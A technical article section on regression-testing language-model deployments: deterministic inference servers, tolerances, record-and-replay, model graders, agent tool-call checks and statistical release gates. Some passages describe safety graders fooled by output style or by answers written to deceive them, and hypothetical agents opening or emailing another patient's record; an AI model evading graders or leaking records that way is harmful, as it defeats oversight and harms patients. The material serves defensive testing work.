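Three newer designs are meant to avoid this penalty. LLM-42 generates text normally, then checks it in stretches of about 32 to 64 tokens. The check recomputes each stretch in a calculation of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. LLM-42 runs this check only on requests for repeatable output.

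BlockLock instead keeps the shape of the calculation constant. A server normally pads every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest, so one long prompt changes the arithmetic for all the others. Under BlockLock, a 150-token prompt might always occupy a row 192 tokens wide in a batch of four, whatever the other three prompts contain. The guarantee no longer holds if the batch size changes.

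Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the server picks a different kernel, or different settings for the same kernel, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them in advance. One model with 70 billion parameters had six such values.

| Remedy | Measured cost against the same server's normal mode |
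|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Over 2 times the latency (Qi and colleagues); 2.8 to 10.3 times the latency per token (Xin and colleagues) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24% to 36% lower throughput (Gond and colleagues); 1.6 to 6.3 times the latency per token (Xin and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | 2% lower throughput when one request in 11 needs repeatable output (Gond and colleagues) |
| BlockLock | 5% to 7% more latency in vLLM, with batches of four (Qi and colleagues) |
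| Detent | 4% to 17% more latency per token (Xin and colleagues) |

The rows are not directly comparable, since each team used its own models, hardware and traffic. The low figures also come from the people who built the systems. Detent's depend on tuning it for the expected traffic, which took 10 to 19 minutes per workload. Settings tuned for the wrong traffic made one test about four times slower. BlockLock's padding added 44% in one test with PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. LLM-42 gets slower as more requests need checking. In tests by Xin and colleagues, its median latency was four to five times Detent's when every request needed checking.

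The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels may hardly matter for a golden-set test. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each on a small model, and its kernels raised the total time from 26 seconds to 42. A nightly test can easily run 16 seconds longer, though a company serving the public could not ignore a 60% increase.

An even simpler option is to give the test its own server and send the prompts one at a time. This removes the effect of the batch, but other sources of variation remain. Qi and colleagues sent a single prompt repeatedly to an otherwise idle Nvidia H100 processor and still got different answers. At the 280th token, one logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and two tokens had swapped ranks. The variation stopped when they disabled one library's attention kernel.

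A deterministic test server can miss safety failures if users get the normal mode. Suppose that on one golden-set prompt, a refusal outscores a harmful answer by a single rounding step. The test server refuses every time, so the hash always matches, but the production server can give the harmful answer when it is busy. Greedy decoding also hides any behaviour that appears only with random sampling.

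### What a customer of a hosted model can control

Many teams use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. These teams can't install kernels, switch to FP32, hold the batch shape constant or choose the graphics processor, so they can use the remedies above only if the provider offers them. LLM-42 would be easy to offer because its design includes a setting that turns on deterministic output for individual requests.

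The customer can still set the temperature to zero, request a dated model version if there is one, fix the date in the prompt, and supply saved tool results. Running each golden-set prompt several times shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, and the tolerance has to allow for that variation.

Silent updates are harder to detect without determinism. If a provider guaranteed bit-for-bit repeatable output, one changed token on an unchanged request would prove that something on the provider's side had changed. Without that guarantee, the token might have changed only because the server was busy, so the customer has to compare many answers from before and after a suspected update.

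### Recording a run and replaying it

Record-and-replay makes a run repeatable by reusing saved results for the unpredictable parts. During the original run, a recorder saves everything that enters the team's code from outside, such as the model's replies, tool results, the time and random numbers. In a replay, the code runs again, but any call it made in the original run returns the saved result.

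When the clinic's assistant confirmed an appointment for the wrong day, the recording captured the patient's message, the calendar's response and the model's reply. If the error was in the code that converts the model's reply into a calendar entry, a programmer can fix that code and replay the conversation. The replay uses the recorded reply instead of running the model again, so it needs no graphics processor. Because every outside input is identical, the outputs can be compared exactly.

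Replay is only valid while the new code sends the same requests as the old code. If the programmer also rewords the prompt, the saved reply was made for a different request. A careful replay tool would compare each outgoing request with the recorded one, perhaps by hash, and stop at the first difference.

For the same reason, replay can't reveal a change in the model. In the example of the man who has stopped taking his medication, the recording contains the old model's advice to call his doctor. If the team switches to a model that congratulates him, the replay still returns the old advice and the test passes, because the new model never runs.

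To test the new model, the team has to call it live and replay only the tool results. The model's output then varies between runs again, and it may make tool calls that weren't recorded. If the old version looked up the man's prescription and the new one searches for side effects first, the recording contains no result for that search. The team then has to run the search live, write a substitute result, or count the unrecorded call as a difference to review.

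## Comparing outputs within a tolerance: numbers, text and model graders

A test that calls a live model has to accept some difference from the baseline. When the output is a number, such as a logit or a safety filter's score, the usual rule is

|*new* − *old*| ≤ *atol* + *rtol* × |*old*|

Here *old* is the stored value and *new* is the value under test. The absolute tolerance, *atol*, is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance, *rtol*, is a fraction of the stored value. With *atol* = 0.01 and *rtol* = 0.001, the new value may differ from a stored value of 200 by up to 0.21. Most of that comes from the relative term, which is included because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. When the stored value is zero, the relative term is also zero, so without the absolute term only an exact match would pass.

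The absolute term can hide a large relative change in a small number. Suppose *atol* is 0.00001, *rtol* is 0.001, and the probability that a model starts a harmful answer rises from 0.00001 to 0.00002. The test passes even though the expected number of harmful answers per million such requests has doubled from 10 to 20, so it is better to compare rare harms as ratios.

### Default tolerances

PyTorch's *torch.testing* describes a function that applies this rule, with default tolerances that depend on the number format. The last two columns show how far these defaults allow a value to move from 0.5 (a typical filter score) and from 24.625 (a typical logit).

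| Format | *rtol* | *atol* | Accepted change from 0.5 | Accepted change from 24.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.008 | 0.39 |
| FP16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00051 | 0.025 |
| FP32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 0.000042 |
| FP64 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000015 | 0.0000026 |

The default tolerances don't depend on how a number is used. In the repeated runs by Qi and colleagues, two tokens swapped ranks when a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5. A test using the BF16 default would accept a fall three times as large.

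PyTorch's function also fails by default when a value is NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero), even if the stored value is NaN too. That default is worth keeping for a safety filter. "NaN ≥ 0.5" is false in standard floating-point arithmetic, so a filter that blocks scores of 0.5 or more would let through a prompt with a NaN score. An optional setting treats two NaNs as equal, so a test using it would pass if the old and new versions both returned NaN.

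### A filter score near its threshold

Suppose a filter blocks any prompt that scores at least 0.5, and the team compares its scores using the FP16 tolerances. One harmful prompt scored 0.5003 in the accepted version and 0.4999 in the new one, a difference of 0.0004. The tolerance is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.5003, or about 0.00051, so the test passes even though the filter no longer blocks the prompt.

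A check on the decision would catch this. The team stores "block" for the prompt and fails the new version if it returns "allow". But if the unchanged filter's score varies by 0.0004 between runs, the decision will sometimes change by chance. In that case, the accepted version was probably already letting the prompt through some of the time. For prompts that the filter must always block, the team could require a margin, such as a score of at least 0.55. If the accepted version scores lower than that, the filter needs improving regardless of how the new version compares.

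### Setting a tolerance from the noise floor

The noise floor is how much an unchanged system's outputs differ between runs. To measure it, a team runs the accepted version several more times and compares each run with the baseline. The repeats should include whatever will vary in later tests, such as server load or the type of graphics processor. Ten repeats on one idle machine will probably give a noise floor that is too low for a busy one.

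A simple tolerance is the largest difference seen in *n* repeat runs. If the system hasn't changed, the next run's difference is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1, so it exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is 9% after 10 repeats and 1% after 99.

How often a tolerance misses a real regression depends on the size of the change the team wants to catch. Suppose the difference between two runs of the unchanged filter is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and a real regression lowers the score by 0.0006.

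| Tolerance | Unchanged system fails | Test misses the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 32% | 2% |
| 0.0004 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.0006 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 0.0008 | 0.006% | 84% |

None of these settings is good, because the regression is only three times the noise. Reducing the noise helps more than adjusting the tolerance. If the noise is independent from run to run, averaging four runs of each version halves it. A tolerance of 0.0003 then gives false alarms 0.3% of the time and misses the regression 0.1% of the time.

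A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. Dutta, Shi and colleagues studied 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020). They then built a tool that reruns a test with different random seeds and estimates how often it would fail by chance. The tool found 11 previously unknown flaky tests in 20 projects.

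Developers who want to avoid chance failures may set the tolerance too loosely. Xia, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Effectiveness and Flakiness of Non-Deterministic Machine Learning Tests*, planted artificial faults in 22 projects and measured how many faults each test caught at different tolerances. For 23 of the 87 tests, they could tighten the tolerance and still keep chance failures rare. They sent 19 of these changes to the developers, who had accepted 14 by publication.

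Teams that test language models often lack such measurements. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a framework for customers of hosted models and admit that they set thresholds by intuition. They ran each prompt three to five times, and some prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. Five runs can easily miss an intermittent fault, because a prompt that fails 20% of the time passes all five about a third of the time.

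### Separate baselines for separate devices

If outputs differ between types of processor, a team can widen the tolerance to cover the differences or store a baseline for each type. Hugging Face's *Writing model tests* recommends separate baselines for Transformers, the company's library of open models. The test looks up the expected text by the kind of device and its hardware generation, and uses a default if it finds no close match.

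The same guide includes a sample test that compares three logits, with both tolerances set to 0.0001, and another that compares up to 20 generated tokens exactly. Checking three logits may be enough to expose a broken implementation, since an error in the main calculation tends to shift all of them, but testers can learn little from it about how the model behaves with users.

The hardware generation alone doesn't identify a device. In a code review on GitHub, a developer reported that Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300 sometimes generated different text, although both have the generation number 9. AMD's engineers had told the developer that such differences were expected as long as the output was sensible. Somebody has to judge whether the MI300's text is sensible before it becomes a baseline.

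### Targets relative to a reference model

MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark that measures how fast computer systems run trained models. A company could gain speed by using lower-precision arithmetic, so the benchmark also sets a minimum quality. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a page from the consortium behind MLPerf, lists many targets as 99% or 99.9% of the same model's FP32 score. For the language model BERT, the reference score on a question-answering test is 90.874, so the two targets are 89.97 and 90.78.

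Even the stricter target would be too loose for some safety measures. If a reference model refuses all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test set, a 99.9% target allows ten harmful answers.

The choice of reference also affects what the comparison can show. In the MLPerf test for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, MLCommons set the target at 99% of the model's score in FP8, an 8-bit format. A comparison with that score can't reveal errors that the 8-bit format introduces.

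MLPerf's image-generation test has upper and lower limits. One of its two measures, FID, estimates how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, and the result must lie between 23.0108 and 23.9501. A lower FID is better, but a result below the range still fails. This makes sense when testing for changes, because an unexpectedly good score is also evidence that the system has changed. A sudden rise in an assistant's refusal rate is worth investigating for a similar reason, since the assistant may have begun refusing harmless requests.

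MLCommons (2026) set the accuracy targets for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, after running the tests several times. A system has to attempt each of the 30 AIME mathematics problems eight times and get at least 199 of the 240 answers right (82.92%). The other targets are 74.95% over five attempts at each question on a graduate-level science test, and 84.68% over three attempts at each programming task.

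This benchmark measures speed on an easier task, summarising health articles, so a company might pass the accuracy test in one configuration and run the speed test in another. To prevent this, MLCommons repeats the science questions in the configuration used for speed and requires the average length of the summaries to stay within 10% of the reference. A team that runs its golden set on a deterministic server could likewise repeat part of the set on a server in production mode.

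### Asking whether a run belongs to an ensemble

Climate scientists had the same problem with their simulations. According to *HECT* (2020), two runs of the Community Earth System Model match bit for bit if they start from the same conditions on the same computing infrastructure. But legitimate changes and optimisations can alter the bits, so *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) calls exact comparison "not useful" for this model. A tolerance on each value doesn't solve the problem either. The simulated atmosphere is chaotic, so a difference in the last digit grows until two runs have different weather on the same day.

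Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, compare a new run with a whole collection of acceptable runs, called an ensemble. The method works as follows:

1. Run the accepted version many times, with a tiny change to the starting conditions each time.
2. Summarise the variables from each run, and use principal component analysis to combine those that tend to move together into a smaller number of scores.
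3. Record how widely the accepted runs spread on each score.
4. Run the new version and calculate its scores in the same way.
5. Fail the new version if its scores are statistically distinguishable from those of the ensemble.

Testing variables together can catch unusual combinations of values that each look normal alone. If accepted runs with heavy rainfall always have thick cloud, a run with heavy rainfall and thin cloud may fail even though both values are within their usual ranges.

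The National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States used the test when it replaced a supercomputer, to check that the new machine's results were consistent with the old one's. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* reports that the test has also detected compiler bugs and errors in the simulated physics. Finding the cause takes a separate investigation. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) extend the method to another simulation, MPAS, in *The ensemble consistency test*.

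*HECT* points out that compressing the data makes real differences harder to detect, and that the method gives no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms or missed errors. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) states that the test checks only whether new results can be told apart from earlier ones, not whether they are right.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, used a simpler version to check a rewritten model of the land surface. They ran the original program ten times, changing the initial soil temperature by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees each time, and used the median difference across the 45 pairs of runs as the noise floor. Over five simulated years, the rewritten model's differences from the original were generally below that floor on 32 variables. Every programming error they found during development had pushed the differences well above it.

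Half of the pairs of acceptable runs differ by more than the median difference, so a gate that used the median as its limit would often block an unchanged program. A gate needs a higher cut-off, such as the 99th percentile.

*SimCT* (2024) applies a similar comparison to language models. For each of 138 questions, the tester collects two answers from model A and one from model B. A classifier scores how well A's two answers match each other and how well A's answer matches B's. If the average scores are close enough, the method treats the models as consistent. On 29 pairs of models already known to be consistent or inconsistent, the reported accuracy was 93%, or 27 correct verdicts. Replacing the classifier's scores with GPT-4o's gave 25 correct verdicts, and using human scores gave 18. People may be poor at spotting small differences that become clear only when averaged over many answers.

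Like the climate test, this detects change in either direction. A new model with better refusals would count as inconsistent.

### Exact text, required fields and forbidden phrases

To judge whether a particular answer is still acceptable, a test needs a rule about the answer's content. An exact match works when only one form of the answer is right, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For longer answers, a test can check for certain content and ignore most of the wording.

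For an example coding assistant, Chishti and colleagues suggest that more than 95% of the database code should pass its tests, every JSON answer should have the right format, and no code should fail a security check. They then tried 25 prompts on seven versions of Anthropic's Claude. Among other faults, one version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. Code generated under the same model name passed a test for safe encoding one day and failed it the next. The researchers suspect a silent update, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain the change.

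On one prompt with missing data, an older version filled in the JSON, while several newer ones returned it empty because of security concerns. Empty JSON is still valid, so a format check alone would pass it. A check for required fields would fail it, although leaving the fields empty may have been the safer choice. Someone who knows what the application should do when data is missing has to set the rule.

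Searching for phrases takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a phrase can appear in an answer that means the opposite. In the case of the man who has stopped taking his medication, a test that requires the words "call your doctor" would pass the answer "There's no need to call your doctor". A test that forbids "stop taking your medication" would fail the answer "Please don't stop taking your medication without advice". Phrase checks work better for things that should never appear, such as a customer's phone number.

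### Similarity scores and negation

A similarity score allows for different wording. ROUGE-1, one of the measures in MLPerf's text benchmarks, is usually calculated as twice the number of words that two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both. MLPerf gives it on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words.

Suppose the stored answer is "It is not safe to take these two medicines together".

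| New answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to take these two medicines together | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| No, taking both at once is dangerous | 11.8 | 0 |

All nine words of the dangerous answer appear in the ten-word stored answer, so its ROUGE-1 score is 100 × 18/19, or about 94.7. The safe answer shares only the word "is" with the stored answer, so no score threshold can accept the safe answer and reject the dangerous one. For comparison, the MLPerf target for the Llama 2 70B model is a ROUGE-1 score of 44.4, averaged over thousands of answers. That average may be a reasonable test of whether a chip runs the model properly, but it doesn't show whether a single answer is safe.

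Embeddings are meant to capture meaning better. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, and the test measures the angle between the lists. This should help with the safe rewording above, but it is less reliable for the missing "not", because the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct!*, found that evaluation measures built on language models underestimated how much a negation changes the meaning of a sentence. Training the measures on sentences paired with their negations made them more sensitive to negation.

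A team can test a similarity measure before relying on it by reversing the meaning of the most important sentence in each stored answer and scoring the altered answers against the originals. If the altered answers score as high as harmless rewordings do, the measure can't serve as a safety check at any threshold.

### Model graders

A model grader is a language model that scores another system's outputs. It can use context, so it is more likely to detect that an answer mentions a doctor only to say there is no need to call one. But it makes mistakes, and its scores depend heavily on its instructions.

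OpenAI's *Evaluations Example* shows a small golden-set test of this kind. The system condenses a list of phone notifications into one line, and the grader labels each of ten summaries correct or incorrect. When the tester rewrites the prompt to ask for needlessly long summaries, the score falls far below the baseline. The grader's instructions define a good summary as "concise and snappy". One of the ten lists includes an alert about an unauthorised login. A summary that left it out would be more concise, and the grader is not instructed to check for missing warnings.

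Even with good instructions, grading errors affect the comparison. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *m* the share of harmful answers that the grader misses, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The share it reports as harmful is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the grader's error rates, *m* and *f*, are the same for both versions, the reported share still rises when *p* rises, provided the grader is better than chance. The comparison becomes unreliable when the error rates differ between versions. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful answers that a safety grader missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Answers written to deceive the grader had a much larger effect, and some graders classified every harmful answer as safe.

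Suppose 5% of answers are harmful in both versions, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If it misses 10% of the harmful answers from the old version, it flags 6.4% of all answers. If the new version's style raises the misses to 34%, it flags 5.2%. The new version then seems safer, although it is just as harmful. A change of model often brings a change of style, so this error is most likely when the team most needs the grader. The team can check for it by having people label a sample of answers from both versions, then measuring the miss rate *m* and the false-flag rate *f* separately for each.

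The error rates can also change when the grader does. If a provider updates the grading model after it has scored the baseline, identical answers may get different scores. The team should therefore pin the grader's exact version, instructions and settings, and store them with the scores. OpenAI's example names its grader only as "o3-mini", without a dated version, which is fine for a tutorial but not exact enough for a baseline meant to last for months.

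Providers retire old models, so a pinned grader eventually has to be replaced. The team can then use the new grader to score the saved answers from both the accepted version and the version under test, and compare the two sets of scores. Even a pinned grader can score the same answer differently each time, for the same reasons that any other language model's output varies. Grading the same saved answers twice measures the grader's own noise, which is part of the variation the tolerance has to cover.

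### Comparing what agents do

An agent's output includes its actions as well as its text. Suppose the clinic's assistant can call software tools that verify a patient's identity, read the calendar, book a slot and send a confirmation. The accepted version made those four calls in that order. A test could compare either the final calendar entry or the sequence of calls.

The table shows how four altered runs would fare. Under "Rules on calls", the identity check must come before the booking, and the agent must never open another patient's record.

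| What the new version does | Final booking only | Exact sequence of tool names | Final booking and rules on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar twice, then books correctly | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Books correctly without checking identity | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Opens another patient's record, then books correctly | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Makes the same four calls but books the wrong day | Fail | Pass | Fail |

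Comparing only the final booking misses the privacy breach, because reading a record leaves the calendar unchanged. Comparing the exact sequence of tool names catches the breach but also rejects a harmless extra look at the calendar. It still misses the booking on the wrong day, because the date is in the details of the call. Comparing those details too would catch the wrong date, but would cause more false alarms when free text, such as the wording of the confirmation, varies.

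Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, generally favours grading the result rather than the steps, since agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't think of. This is sensible for measuring whether an agent can do a task, but for safety, some steps matter in themselves. For example, the insurer's test described earlier had to check the logs for personal data because the debug feature could work perfectly while leaking it.

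A team that wants to compare whole sequences of calls should first measure how often the unchanged agent repeats the same sequence. If it does so in only six runs out of ten, an exact comparison will fail 40% of the time even when nothing has changed. Rules about particular calls avoid most of this noise, but they cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down. An agent that checked the patient's identity, made the right booking and then emailed that patient's own record to an outside address would pass both the final-booking check and the rules on calls, and only the exact comparison would detect the extra call.

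## Turning many comparisons into a pass or a fail

With a tolerance or rule for each output, a golden set of 500 inputs gives 500 results, and the gate has to combine them into one decision. It can block a release when any single case fails, when a slice (a group of related cases) gets worse, or when the score for the whole set falls.

### Case, slice or whole set

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tracked individual predictions as OpenAI's models changed. They compared five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023, treating each of the ten possible pairs as an update. The models labelled texts as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts at temperature zero. The two datasets were 1,000 online comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic.

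Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% broke at least one correct prediction, so a gate that blocked on any failed case would have rejected most of them.

The score for the whole set doesn't show which kinds of cases regressed. On the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderation tool built on these models would have started missing toxic discussions that it used to catch. Accuracy can also be a poor measure when harmful cases are rare. On the online comments, a program that called every comment non-toxic would score 95.9%, while the best combination of model and prompt scored 93.8%.

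Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing by slice and failing the test when a slice's score falls by more than a threshold. In their data, severe cases made up 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the regressions among them. That slice contains only 40 discussions, and the same ones recur in all ten updates, so a few difficult discussions could explain the gap.

The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. One silent update to GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered accuracy on the online comments from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two labelled examples. A team therefore has to test the prompt its product uses.

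Updates also affect some aspects of generated code more than others. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, where code lacks the lines that load the libraries it needs. Readability and maintainability stayed fairly stable across the updates tested.

### Choosing the slices

The GitHub slices came from labels that earlier researchers had added by hand. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) builds slices automatically for agents that fix software bugs. It computes numbers from the log of each run, such as how much the agent switches between exploring, editing and testing. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate groupings and keeps the best, then looks for slices in which the cases are similar and either mostly pass or mostly fail.

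When the agent changes, the system runs a few representative cases from each slice and estimates how much more likely failure has become in each. It then ranks the slices so that a team with a limited budget can test the riskiest ones first. The ranking did better than a random order on every dataset and budget tested, though a random order is a weak baseline.

This approach is risky for safety cases because it relies on a few cases to represent the rest. Suppose a slice holds 50 self-harm prompts and a new version mishandles one unusual phrasing. If the team runs three of the 50 at random, it has a 6% chance of running the failing prompt. For safety, it is better to define slices by type of harm and run every case.

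### Flips between versions

A flip is a case whose verdict changes between versions, and the flip rate is the share of cases that flip. The change in the overall score is

(newly passing − newly failing) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of cases. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so if 30 cases newly fail and 30 newly pass, the score stays the same.

Even a large improvement in accuracy can hide new errors. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one update raised accuracy on the 1,000 online comments from 86.1% to 93.8% with the most detailed prompt, but 1.8% of the previously correct predictions became wrong. That is about 15 comments newly wrong and 92 newly right, a flip rate of nearly 11%.

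Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a similar statistic for the kind of action a system takes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is version *t*'s outcome for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person, or authorising an action. The team estimates *D* on its golden set. If the estimate is above zero, the team inspects the requests whose outcomes changed. Some changes may be improvements, so a value above zero is not in itself a failure.

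Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that *D* can't detect a change in an answer's content when the system still answers. In the medication example, the old and new models both answered, so *D* counts no change. The researchers recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how large *D* is in a typical update.

An unchanged system also produces flips. In tests by Xin and colleagues, 2.5% of final answers changed with server load. A null test, which compares two samples from the same accepted version, shows how many flips to expect by chance.

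### A paired test

Suppose the old version passes 480 of 500 cases and the new one passes 472. Twelve cases newly fail and four newly pass. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired verdicts, uses only the 16 cases whose verdicts changed.

If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that at least 12 of the 16 are new failures is

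[C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.038,

where C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 cases from 16. This is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value also counts results that are equally lopsided in the new version's favour, so it is twice as large, about 0.077. Under the usual 5% rule, the one-sided test blocks the release and the two-sided test lets it through.

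*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the one-sided test on the grounds that only degradation matters. This makes sense for a safety gate if the team chooses the test before seeing the results. A team that checks which direction most flips went and then runs a one-sided test in that direction doubles its false-alarm rate. A team eager to release could also switch to the two-sided test after seeing a one-sided p-value of 0.038.

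Keeping the pairs together makes the test more sensitive. If the team treated 480 out of 500 and 472 out of 500 as results from two separate samples, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.12, because the test would have to allow for one sample containing harder cases than the other.

The paired test gives every flip the same weight. One of the 12 new failures might recommend a lethal dose, and the four new passes might only be improvements in tone. A team can keep a separate list of cases that must never fail. The list has to be short if the verdicts are noisy. If each case has a 1% chance of failing by accident, a list of 20 blocks an unchanged system 18% of the time, and a list of 500 blocks it more than 99% of the time. Re-running a failed case until it passes would prevent these false alarms, but it would also hide a harmful answer that one user in a hundred receives.

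### False alarms across many slices

Testing slice by slice creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a team tests 40 independent slices, and each test has a 5% chance of failing an unchanged model. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each slice fails only if its p-value is below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the slices overlap. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, uses a refinement called the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next smallest with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% and detects at least as many regressions.

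Either correction makes a real regression harder to detect. If *k* cases in a slice newly fail and none newly pass, the one-sided p-value is 1/2*ᵏ*. Five new failures are enough at the 5% level, but a threshold of 0.00125 requires ten. With 500 cases spread evenly over 40 slices, each slice has only 12 or 13 cases, so most of a slice would have to newly fail to trigger the gate. If the team named five safety slices in advance and tested only those, each would need seven new failures. Adding cases to the important slices would help more, since a small decline would then produce more new failures.

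A model can also get slightly worse in every slice without failing any one test. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln(*p*) over the separate tests and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. Five independent slices with a p-value of 0.10 each all pass at the 5% level, but their combined p-value is about 0.011.

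### A non-significant fall may still be harmful

A gate that blocks a release only for a statistically significant fall in the pass rate can miss a serious regression when the golden set is small. If three of 20 cases newly fail and none newly pass, the pass rate falls by 15 percentage points, but the one-sided p-value is 0.125, so the release goes ahead. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that two systems are equivalent or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

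Before the test, the team sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would accept. Afterwards it calculates a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data. The new version is equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides. If the gate only has to prevent harm, the team can use the weaker standard of non-inferiority, which requires the interval to exclude any drop larger than the margin.

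*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an update truly lowers a score by 0.20, the margin is 0.05, and the measured change has a standard error of 0.10. The table shows how often each of three rules would release that update and an update that changes nothing, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Releases the harmful update | Releases the harmless update |
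|---|---|---|
| Release unless the data show a fall beyond the margin | 56% | 98% |
| Release if the measured fall is within the margin | 7% | 69% |
| Release only if the data rule out a fall beyond the margin | 0.08% | 13% |

The strictest rule almost never releases the harmful update, but it blocks most harmless ones because the measurement is imprecise. With 25 times as many cases, the standard error would shrink to 0.02, and the same rule would release the harmless update 80% of the time.

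A drop can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, less than half the chosen margin of 10.

The result for the earlier set of 500 cases is closer to the pass/fail threshold. Using a normal approximation, the lower end of the interval is a fall of about 2.9 points at 90% confidence and 3.2 points at 95%. If the margin is 3 points, the release passes with the 90% interval and fails with the 95% one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses 90% intervals for equivalence, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends 95%, so the team also has to choose the confidence level in advance.

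The margin should depend on how much harm an error can cause. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) accepts a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy, but advises a smaller margin when taking a wrong action is much worse than asking for a human review. If users send 10,000 dangerous requests, a margin of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate allows up to 200 more harmful answers. The gate still needs a fixed minimum score to stop small drops from adding up over time.

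### Repeated runs and stopping early

If outputs vary, running each case several times gives a better estimate of its pass rate. But ten runs of 50 prompts are not equivalent to single runs of 500 prompts. Suppose one prompt passes all ten runs on the old version and fails all ten on the new one, while the results for the other 49 stay the same. Counting the runs as separate cases gives ten new failures and a p-value of about 0.001. This is strong evidence about that prompt, but the results changed for only one prompt in the slice. To test the slice, the team should first combine the runs for each prompt into one result.

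Repeated runs don't always reveal which cases an update might break. Ma and colleagues ran the models 20 times on each input at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model had given the same label every time.

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that don't justify either a pass or a fail. Suppose an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes. A safety gate would normally hold the release while a verdict is inconclusive.

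The obvious response is to keep adding runs and repeating the test, but each extra look gives an unchanged system another chance to fail. A sequential test allows for this. Bhardwaj uses one that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, it keeps a running total:

- Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.118.
- Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.693.
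- The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Otherwise the runs continue.

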